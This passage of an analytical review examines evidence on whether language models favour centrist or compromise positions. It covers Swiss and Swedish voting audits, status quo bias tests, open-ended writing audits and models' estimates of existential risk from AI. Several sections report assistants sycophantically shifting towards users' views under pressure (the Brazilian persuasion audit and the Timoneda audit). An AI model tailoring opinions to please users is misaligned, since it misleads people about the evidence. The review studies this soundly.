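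Barmettler then compared each model's votes with the recommendations of six parties, ranked from left to right. A correlation of −1 between a party's rank and a model's agreement with it would mean that agreement fell with every step to the right. The average correlation was −0.77 on the Smartvote questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums, and it rose for all eight models. If each model had been equally likely to move either way, the chance of all eight moving in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.008, which is the p-value Barmettler reports.

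A positive correlation could mean that agreement peaked in the centre or that it kept rising towards the right, so the scores for individual parties are more informative. Five of the eight models agreed most with The Centre, and Barmettler compares the models to "cautious civil servants". On Smartvote, the models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with The Centre, but on the referendums they agreed with The Centre 22 points more than with the Social Democrats.

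The ballot had no middle option, so agreement with a centrist party doesn't show that models move to the middle when they face real decisions. A centrist party recommends yes or no like any other. It counts as centrist because it sides with the left on some proposals and with the right on others, and a model that agrees with it has picked the same sides.

The two tests also differ in answer format and subject matter. Smartvote has four possible answers and the referendums have two, so agreement was bound to fall, and it did for every party. Barmettler argues that the change of scale could not reverse the direction of the pattern, which seems right if it affects all parties about equally, but warns against reading much into the size of the fall for each party. An ideal test would put the same proposals to the models in both formats.

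A more serious problem is that models may have known the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side on 47 of the 48 proposals. Barmettler accepts that memory could explain this figure but argues that it could not explain the move towards the centre, because remembering a result doesn't determine which party a model agrees with. But this is only true if all parties win equally often. A model that repeated the results would agree with each party as often as that party had won. Suppose a centrist party won 40 of the 48 votes and a left-wing party won 24. The model would agree with the first 83% of the time and the second 50%, so it would look centrist. In Switzerland the governing parties negotiate most policy before it reaches voters, and the centrist parties are often on the winning side.

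Barmettler checked whether the models were recalling vote results by comparing votes held before a model's release with later ones, whose results could not have been in its training data. The rate did not drop significantly on the later votes. However, two of the models had only eight later votes each, so a single vote changed the rate by 12.5 percentage points and the check could easily have missed a real effect.

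Memory poorly explains how some of the other models voted. DeepSeek V3.2 voted with the winning side on only 70% of the proposals, but it followed The Centre's recommendation on 88% and the government's on 89%. Barmettler interprets this as centrism rather than deference to authority, but the 88% and 89% rates are too close to tell which explanation is right.

### Voting for what already exists

Status quo bias is another possible explanation, and it fits the votes of Grok and Mistral. Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals (94%) and Mistral Large on 40 (83%). Grok rejected 91% of the proposals for progressive change and 94% of those for conservative change, while Mistral rejected 78% and 88%. Left-wing parties recommend change more often than other parties, so a model that rejects most proposals will disagree more often with the left even if it has no preference between left and right.

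These tendencies were not very stable. When Grok received the full booklet, with the arguments of both sides, its share of yes votes rose from 6% to 25%. Mistral voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, although it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh versions.

Voting no is only indirect evidence of status quo bias. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reported that Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested for the bias by changing which policy was already in place. In one pair of prompts, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot's answer is no. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot's answer is to keep it.

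The researchers wrote 24 scenarios of this kind and tested each at every whole-number trade-off from 1% to 100%. Six chatbots advised going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% when it was new. Only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot was answering, and two newer models from 2026 behaved the same way. The researchers found no clear status quo bias in advice about recipes or home heating.

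Some preference for existing policies is reasonable, because changing a policy takes money and effort, and its existence suggests that somebody once thought it worthwhile. A gap of 36 points for the same trade-off is harder to justify, particularly since the prompts gave no information about why the existing policy had been adopted. Earlier research, described in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, found a similar pattern in moral dilemmas, where models were more likely than people to endorse doing nothing, even when acting might have helped more people.

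Status quo bias and golden mean bias predict different answers to the turbine question. A chatbot with status quo bias would reject the pause if it were a new proposal and keep it if it were already in place. One with golden mean bias would suggest something in between in both cases, such as pausing only on the busiest nights. Status quo bias alone would also not explain the results in UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, where chatbots proposed soft measures such as public education, because those measures are still changes.

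Status quo bias and golden mean bias are easy to confuse when the existing arrangement is also the middle option. Suppose a library opens 40 hours a week and the town is debating a change to 30 or 50. An assistant that recommends 40 could have either bias. To tell which, a tester can say that the library currently opens 30 hours a week and offer the same three options. An assistant with status quo bias should then lean towards 30, while one with golden mean bias should still lean towards 40.

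### Moderate averages made of strong views

A model can also average out to the centre without taking moderate positions. Suppose two models answer four questions, on taxes, immigration, policing and abortion, on a scale from −2 (strongly left-wing) to +2 (strongly right-wing). The first answers 0 every time, and the second answers −2, +2, −2 and +2. Both average 0, but only the first is moderate on each question. The variance of their answers distinguishes them, since it is 0 for the first model and 4 for the second.

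If the test allows only left-wing and right-wing answers, the variance no longer distinguishes the two models. The first model has to pick a side on each question, and if it picks left twice and right twice, it looks exactly like the second.

Aldahoul and colleagues argue that the moderate averages in earlier research result from strong views on different topics cancelling out. Their study first covered 31 models and now covers 43. They had models answer 46 questions from a large survey of American voters, scored each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, and used the variance to measure inconsistency. But with only these two scores, the variance is always 1 minus the square of the average. A model with an average near 0 therefore always counts as highly inconsistent, whether it has strong opposing views or no views.

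In the current version, the models' survey answers were not especially moderate. The average variance was 0.60 for the models, 0.61 for strong partisans and 0.79 for the median voter. A variance of 0.60 corresponds to giving one side's answer about 82% of the time, and for the models that side was the liberal one. When the researchers scored each model on each issue, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. There were some exceptions, such as Mistral Large, which was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. Overall, though, the models had few conservative positions to offset their liberal ones. The same researchers also found a leftward lean in open-ended answers.

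The models looked more mixed when they played members of Congress voting on 1,221 bills, and even more mixed as Supreme Court justices deciding 1,749 cases, where they sided with each party's appointees about equally often. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that the text of a bill or case seldom makes clear which side is conservative. The models' votes may therefore have followed no political pattern, rather than reflecting strong views that cancel out.

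How liberal or conservative a model was relative to the others also depended heavily on the task. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on the bills and among the most liberal on the voter survey, while Phi 3.5 MoE showed the opposite pattern. Rewording the survey prompt made much less difference, at least for the 33 models that answered most of the questions under every wording.

Other evidence suggests that models' answers can average near the middle either because they are neutral or because strong answers on opposite sides cancel out. Kour and colleagues found that models were consistently neutral on individualism and religion, but gave strong answers that swung from one side to the other on free speech and competition. Averages alone could place all four topics near the centre, although only the answers on individualism and religion show anything like a preference for the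 middle.

### Does an option gain from being in the middle?

All these tests measure where a model ends up. Experiments on the compromise effect, like the one with the three cameras, come closer to testing for golden mean bias. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) explains that someone who picks A over B should not switch to B when C is added, because no fixed ranking of the three produces both choices.

*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports an experiment of this type with job applicants. GPT-4 showed strong signs of favouring an applicant once adding a third made that applicant's qualifications the most balanced of the three, and GPT-3.5 showed weaker signs. When the added applicant was the most balanced, the applicant the researchers were tracking was favoured less, which also fits a preference for the middle. Adding a third applicant doesn't change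 any good reasons an employer may have for wanting a balanced candidate.

This is the most direct evidence of golden mean bias among the forced-choice tests, but it is limited because both models are several generations old and the choice was between job applicants, not positions on a contested question. A model may also repeat the published pattern because its training data included descriptions of the classic experiments. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) used newly written product choices to avoid this problem when it examined the effect in models that imitate individual people.

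In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more recent experiment on moral questions. They took 307 two-option dilemmas, some based on film plots and others on situations that AI systems might face, and added two options to each. One was a compromise that kept an important aim from both sides, and the other was a "reframed" option that changed the nature of the conflict. Fifteen models chose among the four options in shuffled order, and five people judged each dilemma. People and most models chose the compromise more often than any other option.

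Choosing the compromise isn't necessarily a bias here. The researchers required every added option to be realistic and ethically defensible, so many of the compromises may have been better than the original choices. However, in the dilemmas based on film plots, the models tended not to choose compromises when someone's safety was at stake.

The models' choices also depended heavily on who had written the compromise. People had written the added options for 164 of the dilemmas, and GPT-5 had written them for the other 143:

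| Who chose | Compromise written by people | Compromise written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34.8% | 37.8% |
| All 15 models (average) | 25.9% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5 | 32.3% | 69.9% |

A model picking at random among four options would choose the compromise 25% of the time. When people had written the options, models on average chose it only slightly more often than that, and less often than human respondents did. If models were drawn to any option that lies between two others, it should matter little who wrote the options.

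GPT-5 may have written better compromises, but the people in the experiment chose them only slightly more often than those written by humans. Models may instead favour text that resembles their own. Choi and colleagues caution that the two groups of options came from different dilemmas, so the comparison can't establish the cause. Researchers could investigate further by having people and models write compromises for the same dilemmas, then adding more extreme options to test for the compromise effect.

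## Open-ended answers and writing tasks: when models take the middle

People ask assistants for things like an essay on nuclear power, a speech for a union meeting or advice on how to vote, and rarely ask them to fill in a questionnaire. The model can respond to such requests by arguing for one side, describing both, or recommending something in between. Open-ended audits give models requests like these and classify the responses. They have found plenty of balanced text but hardly any recommended compromises, partly because most of the audits have no category for compromises.

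### How an open-ended audit works

To make its test prompts realistic, *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) builds them from the opening messages of 1.77 million real conversations with chatbots. The researchers extracted 212 political issues from these messages, including AI regulation, and 3,916 templates for writing tasks, such as "write a blog about". Each issue has a neutral wording ("the legalization of marijuana"), a positive one that adds "being a good idea" and a negative one that adds "being a bad idea". Combining every issue, wording and template gives almost 2.5 million prompts, and the researchers used about a quarter of them.

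A second language model reads each text and gives it one of six labels: only pro, mostly pro, neutral or ambivalent, mostly con, only con, or refusal. To check this step, two people coded 500 texts by hand and disagreed on 14. The researchers then tried 13 models as coders. The best one sometimes confused "only" with "mostly", but almost never mistook a pro text for a con text or the reverse.

In November 2024, Röttger and colleagues tested eight models on neutrally worded issues. They counted a model as having a clear stance on an issue if at least half of its texts on that issue got the same label, even if the label was "neutral". Each model had a clear stance on more than 70% of the issues. Depending on the model, 55 to 76 issues drew mostly neutral text, and 91 to 111 drew mostly one-sided text. Some of the one-sidedness is welcome, since 25 of the issues concern crimes such as murder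 or hateful ideologies such as fascism. But even a model that was one-sided on all 25 was also one-sided on at least 66 other issues.

Röttger and colleagues extended the test to ten models for the version published in 2026 and found that the models leaned the same way on the vast majority of issues. On 20 issues, all ten were closer to the opinions of Democratic voters in the US than to those of Republican voters.

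The most common one-sided label was "mostly pro", meaning that the text overwhelmingly favours one side but adds a caveat or two. A reader might mistake this hedging for balance.

### The Swedish election study

An audit can also compare models with political parties. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) did this before Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026, testing six models on 107 policy propositions, such as "Sweden should adopt the euro". The researchers took 97 of the propositions from popular online voting guides, which record where each party stands. They translated 77 of the IssueBench templates into Swedish and combined them with every proposition in the three framings, which gave 24,717 prompts per model, or 148,302 in all. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the resulting texts. The researchers plan to have two people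 check 540 of the labels, but that work is unfinished.

The table counts the propositions on which a single label covered at least half of a model's texts, using only the neutral framing.

| Model | Mostly neutral or ambivalent | Mostly supportive | No majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 77 | 7 | 23 |
| Gemini | 43 | 27 | 37 |
| Claude | 31 | 21 | 55 |
| Mistral | 22 | 31 | 54 |
| DeepSeek | 11 | 38 | 58 |
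| Grok | 9 | 50 | 48 |

GPT stands out for balance, and Grok and DeepSeek for taking sides. Surprisingly, no model mostly opposed any proposition, even though the list includes demands from both the left and the right. On a scale from −2 (opposed) to +2 (in favour), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, which two right-wing parties strongly favour. They even leaned towards allowing prison sentences for children (+0.63).

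The models seem to have tended to argue for whatever proposition the prompt contained, possibly because of the wording. The paper's English example of a neutral prompt calls for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already favours one side. Bruinsma and colleagues warn that the lack of opposition may reflect how they chose and worded the propositions. Grok's 50 supportive majorities are therefore weak evidence that it leans towards all 50 propositions. Grok does seem to have some leanings, since it averaged −0.46 on the third legal gender and +1.92 on repealing the act.

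Those averages also combine texts that took different positions. Grok's average of −0.46 comes from 74 texts, of which 12 supported the third legal gender, 37 opposed it and 25 were neutral, so a user who asked once could have received any of the three.

When explicitly asked for arguments in favour, the models supplied them in 83% to 93% of cases, and when asked for arguments against, in 97% to 99%. GPT complied about as often as the others, so its balance is a default that users can override by asking for one side.

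### Does balanced text count as centrist?

The headline of Chalmers University of Technology's press release on the study, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), makes a stronger claim than the paper. In the paper, all six models come closest to the Social Democrats, a centre-left party and Sweden's largest, but by tiny margins. GPT is almost as close to the Center Party, and Grok is almost as close to the Moderates, who lead the right-wing bloc. The researchers compared the eight parties in pairs, making 28 comparisons for each model, and found no statistically significant differences after correcting for the number of comparisons.

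The study therefore gives no good reason to think that any model favours a party. Whether the models are in the middle is another matter, and the paper's measure of distance makes it hard to tell. For each model and party, the researchers calculate

distance = average of |b − p|

where b is the model's average stance on a proposition, p is the party's position, and the average runs over the 97 propositions from the voting guides. The guides give parties four possible answers, so p is −2, −1, 1 or 2 and never 0. If b lies between −1 and 1, as it does for fairly balanced text, the formula is the same as

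distance = average of |p| − average of (b × sign of p)

The average of |p| measures how strongly the party holds its views, whatever they are, while the other average measures how much the model agrees with the party.

A model that writes only balanced text has b = 0 everywhere, so its distance from a party depends only on how strongly the party answers, not on which side it takes. Suppose two parties oppose each other on every proposition, one always answering "completely agree" or "completely disagree" and the other always answering "agree" or "disagree". The model's distance is 2 from the first party and 1 from the second. The model therefore scores closer to parties that answer mildly. If those are the parties of the centre, which seems plausible, the model will look centrist without having expressed a centrist view. GPT comes nearest to this case, and its distances vary the least, from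 1.52 to 1.78, compared with 1.49 to 1.92 for Grok.

Arguing for every proposition has a similar effect. The list includes lower taxes and a new wealth tax, so a model that supports both agrees with the right on the first and the left on the second.

Chalmers University of Technology's claim about the middle could still be right. Most of the models are further from the parties at the two ends of the spectrum than from those in between. But the same pattern would appear if the models had no views and the outer parties had strong ones. Reporting the agreement part of the formula separately would help distinguish these explanations. It would be 0 for purely balanced text, whereas a model with centrist opinions would agree more with the centre parties than with those at either end.

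### The Financial Times analysis

John Burn-Murdoch argued in the Financial Times on 28 March 2026 that chatbots nudge people away from the extremes and "towards more moderate and expert-aligned stances". His article, "Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite", draws on the Cooperative Election Study, an American survey, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026).

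James Rosen-Birch, a critic writing in UnHerd (2026), describes how the analysis worked. Burn-Murdoch set up language models as simulated users, gave half of them political views based on survey data, and had them discuss politics with the leading chatbots. Burn-Murdoch then estimated each user's new opinion as

new opinion = 0.8u + 0.2c

where u is the user's original opinion and c is the chatbot's.

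Averaging of this kind brings users closer together whether the chatbot is moderate or extreme, provided it gives everybody the same answer. Suppose two users stand at 0 and 10 on some scale, and each moves 20% of the way towards the chatbot's answer. If it answers 5 to both, they end up at 1 and 9. If it answers 10 to both, they end up at 2 and 10. The gap shrinks from 10 to 8 either way. If the chatbot repeated each user's opinion, neither would move. Rosen-Birch makes the related objection that chatbots often tell people what they want to hear. He also points out that the experiment behind the 20% weight tested models with instructions to persuade, which ordinary chatbots don't have.

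The averaging does not determine where the chatbots themselves stand. Burn-Murdoch placed ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on the centre left and Grok on the centre right. Even if these placements are correct, they do not show golden mean bias, because a chatbot can reach a moderate position by following the evidence. The phrase "moderate and expert-aligned" does not distinguish between holding a moderate position and following the evidence.

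A chatbot that follows the experts and one with golden mean bias give different answers when the experts are at one end. For example, nearly all the economists on Koehler's panel thought a carbon tax was a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules for cars. A chatbot that follows the experts will say so. One with golden mean bias might say that the two policies cost about the same, which sounds moderate but is probably wrong. When the experts hold an intermediate view, both chatbots would give the same answer, so we couldn't tell which one was biased.

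An analysis meant to detect the bias would therefore report questions with one-sided expert opinion separately. If the chatbots adopt the experts' position fully, they are following the evidence, even though this moves some users away from the moderate view. If they stop halfway, they are showing golden mean bias. An average over all the questions can't distinguish these two cases.

### Declining to take a position

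Balanced text can also come from an assistant that declines to give any opinion. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, built an audit of six assistants around the distinction between declining and holding a balanced view. In most of the 7,500 conversations, a scripted user revealed a view on the topic through small talk. The user then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models sorted the replies, counting an assistant as taking a position if it endorsed a balanced view ("I think both sides have real merit") but not if it set out the two sides and endorsed neither. Timoneda calls the second kind of reply a refusal, although many of these replies discuss the question at length.

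On abortion, GPT-5.5 withheld a position in 7% of its replies. The other five assistants did so in 76% to 100% of theirs, and Google's Gemma did so in all 900. Researchers often score such replies at the midpoint, as Barmettler did with missing answers in the Swiss questionnaire. This can hide strong positions. On Timoneda's scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), DeepSeek looks fairly moderate when its non-committal replies count as 5. But when it did take a position, its replies to strongly conservative users averaged 0.1, and those to some other users averaged 8.2. As a simpler example, an assistant that takes no position three times out of four and otherwise answers 0 would average 3.75, just short of the range from 4 to 6 that Timoneda treats as neutral.

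GPT-5.5 came closest to recommending a middle position. When it took a position with strongly conservative users, its answers averaged 4.8, but they included liberal, conservative and midpoint answers, so only some were moderate. Its answers averaged 6.8 with users who had revealed nothing about themselves and 8.4 with strong liberals. It seems to have shifted from its usual, fairly liberal answers towards the user's views, which happened to bring its average near the middle with strong conservatives.

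On the settled questions of climate change and Nazism, by contrast, five of the six assistants kept the same position whatever the user believed, so there was little sign of false balance. All six were more willing to give an opinion on pineapple on pizza than on abortion, and they tended to share the user's taste. Their reticence therefore depends on the subject, which suggests that it comes from the developers' choices.

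ChatGPT also rarely tells people how to vote, even when it can draw on what it knows about them. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Center for Information Technology Policy, gives preliminary results from a study run in the four days before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Princeton researchers had 160 people send election questions through their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with the memory feature on and twice with it off. In one question, the user named the cost of living as the top concern and asked whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race. Two AI judges found only two outright recommendations among 576 answers to requests for voting advice. With memory on, the answers to the election questions moved towards the user's own party, not towards the middle, by 0.10 standard deviations. This very small shift came from what the answers emphasised. GPT-5.5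 also shifted towards the user on abortion.

The word "moderate" can describe tone as well as opinion. In *LLMs and the generation of moderate speech*, De Keulenaar (2025) uses it for how models handle questions near the limits of what is acceptable, such as by refusing or defusing them. Eight older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, answered 526 controversial questions from Reddit. The models tended to respond to riskier questions with refusals or moral language, and their tone was less consistent on the most controversial ones. A model can argue for almost any position in a calm tone, so these findings don't show whether it favours the middle.

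### When users reverse the question or keep asking

An assistant that holds a middle position should keep it whichever side the user comes from. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tests models for this consistency with about 115,000 pairs of prompts drawn from Wikipedia's coverage of controversies. In one pair, the model has to explain in one answer why sweatshops are bad for workers, and in the other why they are a necessary part of economic development. A judging model rates how far the two answers agree, and the researchers convert the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. A pair scores 100 if the model refuses both prompts and 50 if it refuses only one.

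Neutral answers count as consistent here. A model that sees merit in each side in both answers should score well, as should one that condemns sweatshops in both, so a high score is not evidence of a middle position. A low score is more informative, because a model that attacks sweatshops in one answer and defends them in the other has not settled on any view, moderate or otherwise. The chat version of GPT-5 scored 19 and almost never refused. It evidently wrote what the prompt requested, much as the models in the Swedish study did.

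Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68. Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation between models to refusals, but refusals account for only about 7 of these points. Claude Sonnet 4 refused both prompts in 2.4% of pairs and one prompt in 8.7%, which adds 2.4 + 8.7/2 points. In another 15% of pairs, both answers said they lacked information, which adds at most 15 points. More than 40 points must therefore come from other pairs, where at least one answer engaged with the issue. The published scores do not show how many of those answers took a side and how many hedged.

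Models that give a balanced first answer often lose that balance in a longer conversation. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a user who discussed 38 topics with 13 assistants in five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. The simulated user was for a claim, against it or undecided. In some conversations it asked for the assistant's opinion with growing insistence, and in others it only debated the topic. A judging model then decided whether the assistant agreed, disagreed, stayed neutral or refused.

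In a sample of 289 conversations judged at every turn, only 31.5% kept the same verdict throughout, while 49% began with a neutral answer or a refusal and ended on one side. When an undecided user kept asking for an opinion, 96% of the assistants' answers took a side by the fourth turn. Each of the nine large models was judged neutral with all three kinds of user on at most two of 38 topics. More often, the assistant ended up on the user's side. The median assistant mirrored its users on 50% of topics when they asked for its opinion and on 79% when they debated.

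These results seem to contradict Timoneda's, in which most assistants kept withholding a position after the user pressed them twice. The audits used different models and topics, but Nogueira and colleagues also had the user insist for longer, and their judge counted implicit agreement as a position. Timoneda counted a reply as a position only if the assistant presented the view as its own or stated one side as simply correct. An assistant that says "the evidence favours decriminalisation, but I have no personal opinion" could therefore count as taking a side in the Nogueira audit and as uncommitted in Timoneda's.

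The pressure in the Brazilian conversations also makes them a poor test for golden mean bias. By the third turn, a user who wanted an opinion was telling the assistant to pick a side, which is close to a forced choice. An assistant with a mild preference for the middle might well have dropped it by then.

### Much balance, few recommended compromises

Only three of these results show balanced text: GPT's neutral text on 77 Swedish propositions, the neutral text on a quarter to a third of the IssueBench issues, and most replies about abortion in Timoneda's audit. Only GPT-5.5's midpoint answers to some strong conservatives look like a recommended middle, and accommodating the user explains them at least as well as golden mean bias does. The Financial Times analysis might contain further examples, but only on questions where the experts are not in the middle themselves. The party distances,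 the VAL-Bench scores and the study of tone show neither balanced text nor a recommended middle, and the Princeton and Brazilian results mainly show assistants moving towards their users' views.

Researchers may find few texts that recommend a middle position partly because of how they code the texts. An essay might firmly recommend a compromise, such as Sweden keeping the krona but tying its value to the euro. In IssueBench and the Swedish study, the most suitable label for this essay would be "neutral or ambivalent", which also covers texts that merely list the arguments. In the Brazilian audit, it would have no obvious label.

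Bruinsma and colleagues could fix this by adding a label for texts that recommend something between the two sides. They already have 146,350 usable texts, so they would not need to run the models again. They could then check whether the recommended compromises cluster on propositions where the evidence favours one side. If many of the essays on GPT's 77 neutral propositions recommended such compromises, the case for golden mean bias would be much stronger.

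## What models say about the risks of AI

Probability questions are a convenient way to measure models' positions because an answer such as 10% needs no coding, whereas coders may disagree about whether an essay recommends a compromise. One such question is how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. Language models' answers to it vary far less than AI researchers' answers do. There is much less evidence on how models answer when asked what governments should do about the risk.

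### One question, 241 models

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers to give the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). Kauk took the wording from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

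Each model gave a best estimate, a 90% confidence range, a short explanation and the most likely cause, chosen from a list of four. The models could not search the web. Kauk queried each one five times at every reasoning setting it offered, from none to maximum, and averaged the five answers. The queries cost about $35 in total. The table compares the models' answers at their default settings with those of the researchers who answered the same question.

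| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

Averaging five answers makes the models look more alike than single answers would. Judging by the reliability figures Kauk reports, single answers would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'.

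More expensive models, which Kauk treats as roughly more capable, gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million tokens (short pieces of text) to 13.2% at $16. Longer reasoning barely changed the best estimate but widened the range, mostly by raising the upper end. Compared with medium reasoning, the upper end was 2.7 percentage points higher at the maximum setting and 1.5 points lower with no reasoning.

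Newer models did not give clearly higher estimates than older ones, though the data are consistent with the odds rising by as much as 22% a year, which would take an estimate from 10% to about 14% in two years. Newer models agreed more closely with each other. The standard deviation of the estimates was 5.5 percentage points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among those released later.

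### Where the 10% could come from

The models may be repeating published polls. In 18% of the answers, the explanation contained a word such as "survey", "experts" or "forecasters", and a model can draw on a poll without mentioning it. But a model that repeated the researchers' answer to this exact question should give their median of 5%, or their mean of 16%. The researchers' median was 10% on a similar question in the same survey, about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. The models may be confusing the two questions, since they gave loss of control as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers.

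Other well-known estimates also include a figure of 10%. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Toby Ord put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at about one in six, with AI contributing around 10 percentage points. Published polls and estimates can therefore explain the models' answer, but they contain so many figures that they could have explained an answer of 5% or 16% almost as easily.

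Models may instead blend everything that people have written on the subject, which would explain the narrow spread. If each model's answer were the average of 25 researchers picked at random, the standard deviation would be 23/√25 = 4.6 points, which is what Kauk found. However, those averages would centre on the researchers' mean of 16.2%, not on 10%. Models don't learn from a random sample of researchers, and the articles and forum posts in their training data may well average lower. Checking this would require counting the estimates in a model's training data.

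Golden mean bias is a poor explanation if the middle is 50%, the midpoint of the probability scale, because any pull towards 50% is weak. In the earlier formula, answer = (1 − b)e + bm, an answer of 10% and a midpoint of 50% give a bias b of 0.2 if the evidence supports 0%, and 0.11 if it supports 5%. If the evidence supports more than 10%, b is negative, so the models lean away from the midpoint.

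It is more plausible that models are drawn to the middle of the debate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers it effectively zero. A model that answers 10% can take the danger seriously without sounding alarmed. That answer is also close to 10.6%, the point halfway between the researchers' median and their mean, and on a logarithmic scale it is halfway between 1% and 100%. But with this many midpoints to choose from, most answers between 5% and 50% would be near one of them, so the number by itself is weak evidence of a trained preference for moderate answers.

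Researchers could get better evidence by changing the range of options, for instance by asking for an answer between 0% and 20% in one version and between 0% and 60% in another. They could also compare the same model before and after preference training to see whether training moved its answers towards 10%.

Kauk thinks it unlikely that the models reached 10% by independent judgement. If they were working the answer out, longer reasoning should change it, but on average it hardly did (though increases in some models could have offset decreases in others). The best evidence for independent judgement is that more expensive models gave higher estimates, since more capable models might better understand what AI can do. But the typical estimates, from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, all lie between the researchers' median and mean, so the expensive models may just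 have absorbed different human estimates.

Human writing is therefore the most likely source of the models' estimates, whether they repeat particular polls or blend many opinions. How much preference training adds is unknown. Kauk suggests checking whether models still give these estimates when developers leave published figures out of the training data.

The 10% could also depend on the prompt. Kauk used only one, in English, and people's answers to such questions can change enormously with the wording. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question included the odds of some other unlikely events for comparison. If models responded to such examples in the same way, they might all agree on a tiny number.

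### Models that agree about a question that divides people

Chatbots that all put the risk of human extinction from AI at roughly 10% can make experts look more united than they are, whereas false balance makes them look more divided. A worried user who checks one chatbot's answer against two others will probably get similar figures, and may reasonably conclude that the question is more or less settled, even though three AI researchers might have said 0%, 5% and 60%.

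The three chatbots are poor checks on one another because they were trained on much of the same text. For the same reason, 241 models provide far fewer than 241 independent opinions. Newer models agree with one another more, which could mean that they are getting closer to the truth or that their training data and methods are becoming more alike.

Groups of people, by contrast, can differ sharply from each other. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 study of an audience at Harvard University, used nearly the same question, and the median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. People who choose to attend an event on this subject are not typical. Even so, a chatbot that told this audience that 10% was the accepted view would be misdescribing the audience's own views.

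Agreement between models is not in itself a fault, however. If 241 librarians read the same surveys and each summed them up in one number, their numbers should be close together. The spread would show how consistently the librarians summarise, not how much the researchers disagree. The models' narrow spread is misleading only if users take it as a measure of how certain the answer is.

Whether 10% is a good summary depends on what the user wants to know. The median, 5%, describes a typical researcher's view, but the mean is more useful to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention. If nine researchers say 5%, one says 100%, and each is equally likely to be right, that person should act on a probability of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%. By the same reasoning, the survey supports using its mean of 16.2%. An answer of 10% is a little high as a description of the typical researcher's view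 and a little low for planning, but it would not badly mislead a user in either case.

### Two ways to answer a user

An assistant that gets the question could reply "about 10%". Or it could reply along these lines:

> Nobody knows, and experts disagree widely. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5%, but some said zero and at least one in twenty said 70% or more. They disagree partly about whether people will be able to control systems more capable than themselves. The survey is three years old, and some researchers at leading AI companies now give much higher figures.

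The short reply is easy to remember and use, and a user who wants a number may find anything else evasive. But it leaves out the disagreement, which is probably the survey's most important finding. It also gives the user no way to judge whether new evidence should change the figure.

The longer reply gives the user something to think about by identifying what the experts disagree on. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes one camp that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Field also found that many machine learning experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Grace and colleagues observe that researchers who had thought more about the risks seemed to give higher estimates. This might be because the arguments are convincing, or because people who are already worried spend more time on them.

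Describing the disagreement as "some say zero and others say 70%" would also be a kind of false balance, because it makes the extremes sound as common as the answers between them. Giving the median helps to prevent this, as would giving the share of researchers who answered at least 10%, which was between 41% and 51% depending on the wording. An assistant could also mention that only 15% of the researchers invited to the survey took part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cautions that AI experts have no track record of predicting human-level AI, so it is hard to know how reliable their estimates are.

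An assistant can describe the disagreement among experts and also give a number. An answer such as "Experts disagree widely, and if I had to pick one figure I would say 10%" is hedged, but it still gives an estimate that the user can challenge.

### A survey from 2023

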